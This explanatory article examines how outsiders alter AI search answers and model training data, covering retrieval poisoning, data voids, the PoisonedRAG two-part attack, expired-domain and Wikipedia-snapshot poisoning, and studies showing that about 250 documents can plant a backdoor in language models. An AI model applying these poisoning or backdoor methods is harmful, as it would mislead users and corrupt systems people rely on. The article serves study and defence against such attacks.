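# How outsiders can change AI search answers, and how more complex web retrieval affects the risk

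## How an AI search answer is made and who controls each step

In AI search, a system looks up web pages and a language model writes an answer from them. (A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it.) Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, work this way, and so do the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude when they search the web. People outside the companies that run these systems write and control most of the pages, and someone who publishes or edits the right page can change the answer.

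In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how hard that is. He posted an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place, above some real reporters, who had given permission, and some invented ones. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated his text almost word for word, while Claude did not repeat it. A second page, about traffic police who are good at Hula-Hooping, also worked, and Germain had invented every officer on it. His interviewer searched for the phrase during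 the recording and read out an AI Overview that named two of them.

Two joke pages by one reporter are too few to show how often this works. A later test had more mixed results. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that researchers had posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers had no success with most of their other topics. Following a question through the system helps explain why some pages reach the answer and others don't.

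### From the question to the answer

Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) all describe the route in their documentation. It differs in detail from product to product, but the division of labour is roughly this:

| Step | Whose words | Who runs the machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the question into search queries | The model's, based on the user's | The AI company |
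| Looking up and ranking pages | The publishers' | A search engine, which may belong to another company |
| Extracting a snippet or a page | The publishers', cut down by software | The search engine or the AI company |
| Assembling the model's input | The AI company's, the user's and the publishers' together | The AI company |
| Writing the answer and its links | The model's | The AI company |

When someone asks which technology journalists can eat the most hot dogs, the model may search the web or answer without searching. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information, or on something outside its training data. It answers directly when asked about established facts or mathematics, or when making small talk. Developers can encourage or discourage searching with their own instructions. If the model doesn't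 search, a page published yesterday can't affect the answer.

If a search does happen, the model first rewrites the question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send out the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and follow up with something narrower, such as the code name of one drug. The user's saved memories can affect the wording too: a user who has mentioned being vegan may get a search for vegan restaurants after asking only for restaurants nearby. Google, in its guide for website owners, calls its own version "query fan-out". A question about a weedy lawn sets off several searches at once, among them one for the best herbicides and one for removing weeds without chemicals. So the publisher of a page has to match queries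 that no human typed. (Deep-research agents, which break one question into many searches and write a long report, go round this loop many more times.)

The queries then go to an index, the stored copy of the web that a search engine searches. For AI Overviews, Google uses its own index and its ordinary ranking systems. A page qualifies only if it is in that index and Google is allowed to show it with a snippet, the short extract beside a search result. The site must also take part in Google's AI features. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch that lets owners take their site out of AI answers without hurting its place in the ordinary results. The switch covers only the owner's own site, so when a careful publisher opts out, only Google can remove the less careful sites that stay in.

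ChatGPT gets its search results from a more complicated mix of sources. OpenAI rewrites the query and may send it to outside search providers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as one provider for business and university customers. OpenAI also has its own crawler, index and cache. Some customers can restrict ChatGPT to this stored material, which OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* recommends for organisations with strict rules on data. This keeps queries away from outside search companies but gives little protection against planted text, and OpenAI warns that stored pages can still contain false information or malicious instructions. OpenAI says only that ranking depends on "multiple factors".

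The model may read only part of a highly ranked page. AWS's *Web Search* describes one operation that returns titles, addresses and snippets, and another that fetches the stored text of a particular page. OpenAI's *Web search* likewise lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and developers can set how much of the search results goes into the model's input. Anthropic's basic tool loads every result into the model's input, but in the newer versions Claude first writes and runs a small program to filter out irrelevant material. A snippet could easily include Germain's ranking and leave out whatever else on his site would have made a reader suspicious.

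What survives goes into the model's input, next to the user's question and the company's own instructions. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, write this step as a formula:

M(Q ‖ S(Q)) = R

Q is the query, S(Q) is what the search engine returns for it, and the double bar joins the two end to end. M is the model and R is its response. An attacker who can't change M or Q can still publish something that changes S(Q) to S′(Q), which changes the response to R′.

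A language model reads text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company's instructions, the user's question and a sentence from a stranger's blog all become tokens in that sequence, with no built-in mark to show who wrote them or how far to trust them. Luo and colleagues note that language models have trouble telling a user's instructions from outside text. Developers can put special markers around web text and train the model to treat everything between them as information, not instructions. That helps, but the markers are tokens too, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow the distinction. A well-written database program, by contrast, passes commands and data through separate channels, so a customer's name can't turn into a command.

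Finally, the model writes the answer, and the system attaches links. Luo and colleagues distinguish references, the pages cited beside particular statements, from sources, the pages the system visited. OpenAI tells developers that the list of sources is often longer than the list of references. The model may therefore have received a page that isn't linked beside any statement, and a user who checks only the visible citations won't see it.

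### What the model remembers and what it looks up

Retrieval, the choosing of pages or passages to give to the model for a particular question, explains how Germain's hot dog page reached AI answers so quickly. It changes the text the model has for that one answer and leaves the model itself unchanged. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of text, and what the model learns stays until the company trains it again. Training stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. It doesn't explain the page's quick appearance, because the page was only a day old and described a 2026 contest. Gizmodo mixed up the two processes when it attributed the page's success to companies that scrape the web indiscriminately and feed the results into their models.

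Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, makes the same distinction in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report on businesses that sell favourable mentions in AI answers. He advises first asking whether a problem arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer. People in China sometimes speak of "brainwashing" an AI, but Lian thinks the word needs quotation marks because these businesses mostly do something closer to planting doctored files in the material the model consults.

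The two can conflict. On a subject that thousands of old pages cover, the model already has information in memory that can counter a strange new claim, and a search also returns many other pages. Germain similarly says he would trust AI on Plato's main ideas, where a million sources agree, but not on product recommendations, local businesses or fresh news. His hot dog ranking had no competition because it filled a data void, a question on which so few reliable pages exist that a handful of new ones can take over the results. Gizmodo pointed out that Google's figures for searches on the topic were a flat line. That shows a lack of searches rather than a lack of pages, though both are surely true of competitive eating among technology reporters.

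### Retrieved, then used

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, set out two conditions that planted text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text has to be among the top results for the queries that the system sends. Under the generation condition, the model has to use the text, so that it shows up in the answer. The chance of changing an answer is therefore a product:

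P(answer changes) = P(retrieved) × P(used, given that it was retrieved)

Exposure occurs when planted text reaches the model, and endorsement occurs when the final answer asserts or recommends what that text claims. If a system retrieves a planted page in one run out of five, and the answer endorses the page's claim in half of those runs, the page changes one answer in ten.

Some time after the BBC test, ChatGPT still retrieved Germain's page but no longer presented its claim as fact. When Gizmodo tried the question, ChatGPT at first made up a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real data, it linked to the page and described the claim as coming from a single misleading or humorous source.

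Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to catch on. Claude may not have searched, its search may have missed the page, or it may have read the page and discounted it. Only in the last case would the model deserve credit. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell which step was responsible, so claims that one chatbot is "harder to fool" than another call for caution.

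In May 2026, Mochizuki and Noguchi collected 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have newer successors. They sorted the cited pages by how hard it would be for an outsider to place text on them. Personal sites and open platforms, where anyone can publish without an editor, made up 12.9 percent of Gemini's citations in the US and 17.2 percent in Japan, but 0.1 percent or less of GPT-5's. By that measure, a page like Germain's had a decent chance of being cited by Gemini and almost none of being cited by GPT-5, at least on party politics.

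It is harder to tell whether the search engine or the model is responsible. The AI companies do not disclose which search engines they use, so Mochizuki and Noguchi ran the questions through Brave, an independent search engine, and compared the results. The share of a party's own official pages among GPT-5's citations differed from the share in Brave's results by 22 to 50 percentage points on average, depending on the country and on whether the party was in power. For Claude, the difference was 0.3 to 27 points. GPT-5 may have selected the official pages from mixed results, or its actual search supplier may have returned more of them than Brave did. The paper leans towards the view that search affects the risk more than the model's choice of sources does. That is plausible for Claude and Gemini, but the comparison can't settle the question for GPT-5.

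### A list of links and a single answer

People have always gamed search engines, and a list of links was never neutral, since someone's ranking formula put it in order. But the list left readers to judge the pages for themselves. A reader who opens Germain's site sees that the man ranked first also owns the website and, as Germain says, may suspect bias. In *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), Lily Ray, the search consultant who alerted Germain to the problem, contrasts the old "10 blue links" with what she calls a "one true answer" world.

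Readers often judge a claim by clues outside the claim itself. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how a real company's fictional website and Google's unreliable AI answers made him think he had missed something major, just as he was finishing a story for the newsroom ProPublica. One oddity was that a multinational oil storage company shared its phone numbers with a Houston baklava caterer, a taxi service near Dallas and an OB-GYN office. A person looking at the pages can notice this, but a summary of what the oil company does would not need to include it.

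Few people open the eighth result on a search page, but a system that loads every result into the model's input includes the eighth along with the first. A planted page can therefore have some influence on the answer without reaching the top.

AI answers include links, but Germain says that people click on them less than they used to click on search results. He says the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by up to 70 percent for some kinds of search. He gave that number in conversation, without a source, so it is better to treat it as a rough upper figure. He adds that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information given in the answer.

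### What counts as altering an answer

The hot dog page is false evidence, meaning that its author knew it was untrue and put it where a system would find it. Researchers call this retrieval poisoning, a term that also covers promotional text that someone plants to change the answer.

Covert promotion is harder to identify because every sentence in it may be true. Typically, a company publishes a blog post that compares the best products in its field and puts its own first. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT drew on such posts about 44 percent of the time when asked for the best product of some kind. Readers of the post can see whose blog it is, but the AI answer repeats the recommendation without disclosing the company's interest in it.

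Planted instructions are text on a page that is addressed to the model and meant to direct what it does, not to make a claim about the world. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the user never typed the instructions. When it works, it does so because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as a single stream of tokens.

Honest content, such as a first-hand product review, a health agency's new advice or a newspaper's correction, passes through the same index, ranking and extraction as manipulative content like Germain's contest. Google encourages site owners to publish original, first-hand material if they want to appear in its AI answers, while its spam policies now expressly forbid attempts to manipulate those answers. Generative engine optimization (GEO), the trade of writing and placing content so that AI search retrieves, cites or recommends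 it, covers both honest and dishonest work. The two differ in whether the text is true and whether its author is open about who is behind it, and a ranking system can't determine either from the page with any certainty.

Corrections also have weaknesses. OpenAI does not promise to refresh its stored copy of a page by any particular time, so an old version can remain after the author corrects the page. Debunking a claim also requires repeating it. After Germain's story came out, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that put herself first, but the chatbot (Germain could not remember which) kept naming him. Germain's best guess was that this happened because several pages by then mentioned his title, including the BBC article in which he explained that it was fake.

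## False text in the data that models are trained on

Germain's hot dog page reached AI answers through search within a day. Text can also get into a model's training data, and it can then affect answers even when the model doesn't search.

Much training data comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Some developers run their own crawls, and many start from ready-made collections. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and Wikipedia both publish regular snapshots of everything they hold. Other collections only list web addresses with a caption or label for each, because the maintainer can't afford to store the content or has no right to distribute it. Anyone who wants the content has to download it again from each address. Developers then filter the data, remove duplicates and train on the rest.

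### Expired domains and timed edits

When a domain name in a dataset's list of web addresses lapses, whoever buys it controls what those addresses return. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the cost of exploiting this in ten datasets, most of which paired images with captions (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023). For $60 a year, they could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of each dataset, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. In a private test, they replaced only 1,000 images in a copy of that dataset and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled the picture they had targeted 60 percent of the time.

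A purchase like this affects only people who download the data afterwards, so the researchers checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned only error messages and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already tried this attack and found none.

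False text is harder to keep on Wikipedia, because editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. If a false edit is live when the copying program reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the website a minute later. The copying followed a predictable schedule. Using that schedule and 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put false text into the snapshot copies of 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent. These estimates assume that nobody blocks the attacker. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep anyone from reaching those percentages.

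Some of these weaknesses have been fixed. Six of the datasets now include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image, so downloaders can discard any image that doesn't match. This loses a lot of data. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched exactly, though many of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so trusted editors have time to review recent changes. A general crawl has no trusted original to compare pages against and no editor to notice bad ones, so an outsider can still publish a page and wait for a crawler to copy it.

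### The 250-document study

Earlier research usually assumed that an outsider would need to supply a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or internal numbers, and each was trained on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger phrase, which in this case was writing gibberish.

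The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size tested, and about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The last column below shows how many poisoned documents would have been needed if the attack required a fixed share of the training data, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

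| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

This is likely because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues planted a switch from English to German in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. These results make the older Wikipedia estimate look more worrying. Souly and colleagues calculate that it equals roughly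 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used open training set, which is far more than 250 documents.

The number may not apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. When the researchers continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Commercial models go through a lot of further training before release, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage, survives it.

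*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) studies that question in small models that learn to turn requests into computer commands. At 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the backdoors survived clean post-training. The poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and before post-training they scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer running ordinary tests wouldn't have noticed. However, one of the two poison designs worked much less well, and the poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, hundreds of times the share in Souly's largest model. The study therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor from a few hundred documents would last. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and that gibberish is far simpler to plant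 than a behavior such as leaking data.

### Why a belief is harder to plant than a trigger

The study shows that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot repeat any false claim. A good trigger is a string that hardly ever appears anywhere else, so the poisoned documents provide nearly all the evidence of what should follow it. A false date for the first moon landing would have to compete with an enormous number of pages that give the right one. The model would also have to give the false date however the question was worded, while a backdoor only has to respond to one phrase.

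*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The belief rate, their measure of how far the model accepted the facts, was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. So 250 documents would presumably have brought it to about 0.3, and adding more would have raised it little. This was an easy setting for an attacker, because the researchers trained a finished model directly on the documents, without a crawler that could miss them or a filter that could remove them.

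*Layer of Truth* (2025) shows competition from true text more clearly. It defines a belief as the model's preference between a true and a false ending to the same prompt, then continues the model's training on a mixture of true and false versions and varies the false share. The lowest share it lists as an example is 10 percent, though nobody has shown that this is a threshold. If 10,000 pages state a fact correctly, reaching 10 percent would take about 1,100 false pages, while for a fact with 20 correct pages it would take three. Obscure subjects are therefore probably more vulnerable in training, as they are in search, though the Qwen result suggests that three documents wouldn't have much effect on their own.

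False text can still do harm when the model seems to have resisted it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents that contained no trigger, then gave them a game that required knowledge of capital cities. For some facts, a model answered a direct question correctly but still leaned towards the false answer in the game. The researchers also used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Models trained on the posts sometimes did not repeat the inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. A developer who checks for poisoning by asking the obvious question could miss both effects.

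### Compared with retrieval

| | Training data | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Typically months: a crawler has to save the page, then the developer has to train and release a model | Hours or days |
| Persistence | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model; an old snapshot can carry the text into later models too | As long as the page stays in the index and ranks well enough |
| Cost | About 250 documents for a simple trigger in a test model; unknown for a false belief in a commercial one | Sometimes a single page, if it fills a data void |
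| Removal | Deleting the page leaves the trained model unchanged; more clean training may weaken the effect | The search company can drop the page, or the AI company can block it |

Someone who wants a particular claim to appear in AI answers this month will do better to target retrieval than training data. Retrieval also gives quicker feedback. Germain could check a chatbot's answers the next day to see whether his page had worked, whereas someone poisoning training data may wait most of a year to find out that a filter removed everything. Poisoning training data is more useful to a patient attacker who wants a hidden behaviour, or one that persists when the user turns search off. The same page can also serve both purposes if it is in a search index now and is added to a training set next year.

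### r/poisonai and the president's rabies

Some people now openly try to corrupt training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing movement that aims to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them bad information. Its best-known community is r/poisonai, a Reddit discussion board that dates from January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members post absurd claims as news. In one headline, quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, US regulators rule that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup. Reddit told AdNews that it hadn't acted against the group because the content is "clearly satire".

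This looks like a weak way to spoil training data. The board's purpose is clear from its name, so a developer can exclude all of it with one rule. Most of the jokes also appear only once or a few times, and in the Qwen experiment, one document per fact had very little effect. The exception is a joke that Vice President JD Vance has died of rabies, which members have repeated many times.

In June 2026 Search Assist, the feature that writes short answers above DuckDuckGo's search results, repeated that joke as fact, stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after catching it from Vance. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the error to poisoned training data. AdNews similarly writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed and regurgitated" the posts.

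The dates make the training explanation very unlikely. The story dates Trump's death to June 7, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the false answer on June 25. DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, and Dellinger lists several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. One of those companies would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it, and DuckDuckGo would have had to adopt it, all in about two and a half weeks.

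Search explains the case without any such rush. DuckDuckGo's help page says that Search Assist scans the web and generates a brief answer from what it finds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited two pages, a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The company said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result. The citations are better evidence that the answer came from search than the quick fix is, since a company can also block an answer that comes from a model's memory. In the screenshot that circulated, somebody had asked when Trump died of rabies, which was a data void like the one Germain's page filled.

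WKNA49 seems to have mattered a good deal. Tom's Guide took it for an official news channel, but Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI and drew its story from r/poisonai. The site's rewriting removed the clues that would have made the joke obvious to a person reading the Reddit posts, and Search Assist had a page in the style of a news report. One of the posts gave Vance's age as 205 and had Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, recommending the bite based on an article he wrote in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet. In WKNA49's version, the crayon article became "literature Kennedy produced during his youth".

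Even so, the posts may since have entered the training data of newer models. Researchers could check by asking such a model about Vance's health with search turned off. The same test would help in the dispute over whether text from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, has got into the models themselves or only into their search results.

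## How an outside page reaches the model

A page from the Pravda network, like Germain's hot dog page, can affect an AI answer through search only if a search engine selects it from the other pages on the subject. That selection depends largely on two ways of scoring a page against a query, one based on words and the other on meaning.

### Scoring a page against a question

BM25, a standard formula for keyword ranking, gives a page points for each query word it contains. Rare words add more points than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds fewer points than the last. The formula also corrects for length, so that long pages don't rank higher just because they contain more words.

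Suppose someone asks, "Which travel kettle is safest for hotel rooms?" A testing laboratory has published a report on what happens when twelve "portable water heaters" boil dry, and a company that sells kettles has published a page with the question as its title. A search engine that matches keywords would look for "travel", "kettle", "safest", "hotel" and "rooms". The seller's page contains all five words and the laboratory's report may contain none, so the seller's page ranks higher.

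Embedding similarity can recognise that a portable water heater and a travel kettle are much the same thing. A model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and its training makes texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The search system then compares directions with the cosine formula:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the page's. q · d is the sum you get by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in d. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The formula's result runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

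Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them has a neat label. Three invented ones are enough to show the problem:

| | Travel kettles | Safety | Laboratory methods | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 | 2 | 0 | |
| Laboratory report | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Seller's page | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.99 |

The report's score is (3×2 + 2×2 + 0×3) / (√13 × √17), or 10 / 14.87, which is about 0.67. The seller's page scores (3×4 + 2×2 + 0×0) / (√13 × √20), or 16 / 16.12, which is about 0.99. The report scores lower because it includes laboratory detail and the question doesn't mention laboratory methods, even though that detail is the best reason to trust the report.

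Neither formula measures whether a page is true. Large search engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites and the age of a page, and some systems have a language model re-rank the results. An outsider's new page usually does worse on those signals than on similarity.

### Text in two parts

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed an attack around this weakness. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) They split each planted text into two parts:

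P = S ⊕ I

The symbol ⊕ means that the attacker joins two pieces of text, S and I. S resembles the target question, so the system retrieves the joined text. I supports the false answer, for example that Apple's Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI, so the model uses it. S and I serve the two conditions in Mochizuki and Noguchi's account, retrieval and generation respectively.

An attack that planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones succeeded 97 percent of the time. The size of the collection gives little protection because only passages close to the question are likely to be retrieved. If a system retrieves five passages, all five can be planted texts, leaving the model with no contrary evidence. The researchers achieved this success rate without seeing inside the retrieval system.

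The 97 percent result doesn't carry over to Google or ChatGPT. The researchers put their texts straight into the collection, whereas a web publisher has to wait for a crawler to find the page and a search engine to index it. The researchers also knew the exact question, while AI search rewrites questions into queries that the publisher never sees. Search engines also use those other signals, which can keep an unknown site out of the top results however well its text matches the query.

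An attacker targeting a company's private collection mostly has trouble getting a document into it, since it may contain only documents that staff have chosen. Planting text on the open web is easier, and Mochizuki and Noguchi point out that a system searching the web has to assume malicious pages are already there. The attacker's difficulty on the web is getting the planted text to rank.

### Writing pages for AI search

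Aggarwal and colleagues named generative engine optimization in a 2024 paper, *GEO*. They studied the second of the two conditions, which is how a page's owner can get more of it into the answer once the system has retrieved it. In their tests, adding citations to a page ranked only fifth in the search results raised its presence in the answer by as much as 115.1 percent. Adding citations this way doesn't help a page that the system never retrieves.

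Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, looked at both conditions. They gathered 15 features that earlier work had linked to success or failure in AI search, such as statistics, expert quotes and an authoritative tone. They gave ChatGPT 282 difficult research questions and compared the relevant pages it retrieved with relevant pages it didn't. Pages that used technical terms accurately had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics near the top had 2.1 times the odds. Keyword stuffing was associated with about 63 percent lower odds and, surprisingly, fluent prose with odds about a third lower. These are correlations, and pages full of technical terms and statistics may also tend to be on better-known sites.

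The advantage did not show up when the team published its own pages. The team gave 46 pages all five of the most promising features and left them out of another 10, and it detected no difference in how often AI answers picked the pages up. The comparison group was small, but the results were enough to rule out the features doubling or halving the odds. GEO may help a page beat its competitors, but these pages probably didn't benefit because each was about something the researchers had made up, and so had hardly any competitors.

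### Data voids

Before AI search existed, Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in ordinary search engines and identified five ways manipulators exploit them. Guerra and colleagues adapted all five. A manipulator can publish about breaking news before reporters have the facts. After the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before official information. The other four ways exploit voids around a newly coined term, an old term that reputable writers no longer use, an unfamiliar name for a familiar thing, or a loaded question, typically about a conspiracy, that no reliable page answers.

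A manipulator can use a void only once someone searches for it. Guerra and colleagues imagine a comment on a parents' forum that praises "Ulvexa", a supplement that doesn't exist, and urges others to look it up. A parent who then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children feels they are checking the claim independently, but every page the chatbot can find may come from the person who made the claim.

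The team created 56 voids of these five kinds and put one page in each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. After 25 days, the team questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, collecting 504 answers. The planted pages appeared in 31 percent of the answers.

That percentage counts any answer that cited the page, used its content or only listed it as a source, so it is higher than the rate of endorsement would be. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, 40 included a warning or an expression of doubt.

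How often the models used the planted page depended most on where it was hosted. When it was on a site more than six years old, Gemini used it in 78 percent of answers, Sonar Pro in 52 percent and ChatGPT in 38 percent. When it was on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand, Gemini used it in 14 percent, Sonar Pro in 30 percent and ChatGPT in 43 percent. When it was on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to discover, none of the 135 answers used it. A page has to be in the search index before a model can retrieve it, even in a data void, where it has no competition.

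### The dispute over the Pravda network

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, brought the Pravda network to wide attention in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. NewsGuard took this as a sign that the network was deliberately publishing text for chatbots to pick up, a practice now often called "LLM grooming".

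Alyukov and colleagues disputed that later in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In their test of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a note that the source was disputed or unverified. Guerra and colleagues note that Alyukov's team attributed these references to data voids rather than a flood of disinformation. On some narrow questions, there was little to find except the network's pages.

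The prompts account for at least part of the gap between a third and 5 percent. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Writing a false article on request is a safety problem, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get from a search. The two groups also counted different things. A chatbot can repeat a claim that appears on a Pravda site without getting it there, since the network mostly recycles material from elsewhere, whereas a link to a Pravda page at least shows that the system found the page.

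Alyukov and colleagues have the better explanation of when the links appear. There is little sign of Pravda pages in answers to questions that reliable outlets have covered well, where they should also appear if volume alone were enough. Guerra's experiment fits this explanation too, because a single page was often enough. But this evidence doesn't show what the network's owners intend. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots but couldn't predict which obscure questions people would ask might sensibly publish a page on everything. Both tests used chatbots from 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

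A more recent case has better evidence of intent. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) recounts the Guardian's reporting on an Israeli-funded body that presented itself as an American think tank. Its website published a hundred reports in nine days, including 73 within two days. None had a byline. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote that an advertising firm created the site and that the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The number of reports is evidence of the effort involved, but it doesn't measure how many AI answers changed.

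### The invented concept

The invented concept that Southern reported on comes from a study by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. The team, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested ten AI search tools in March and April 2026. They recorded which sites each tool tended to cite, then published 27 articles on nine of the often-cited sites that let them post. The articles covered three topics, and each article contained invented names and numbers that the researchers could look for in the tools' answers.

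The concept was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to reduce cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks. Eight of the ten tools cited it within seven days, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity, the four that mainly serve the English-language web. The other two topics did much worse. The percentages below cover only tools that cited an article on the topic, counting from the day each tool first cited one.

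| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented ergonomic keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the whole week and across all ten tools, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent repeated an invented detail. People have written a lot about AI and programming jobs, so the planted articles on that topic competed with many other pages. The keyboard didn't exist either, but the questions about it included comparisons and buying advice, which probably brought in pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because the topics differed in several ways at once.

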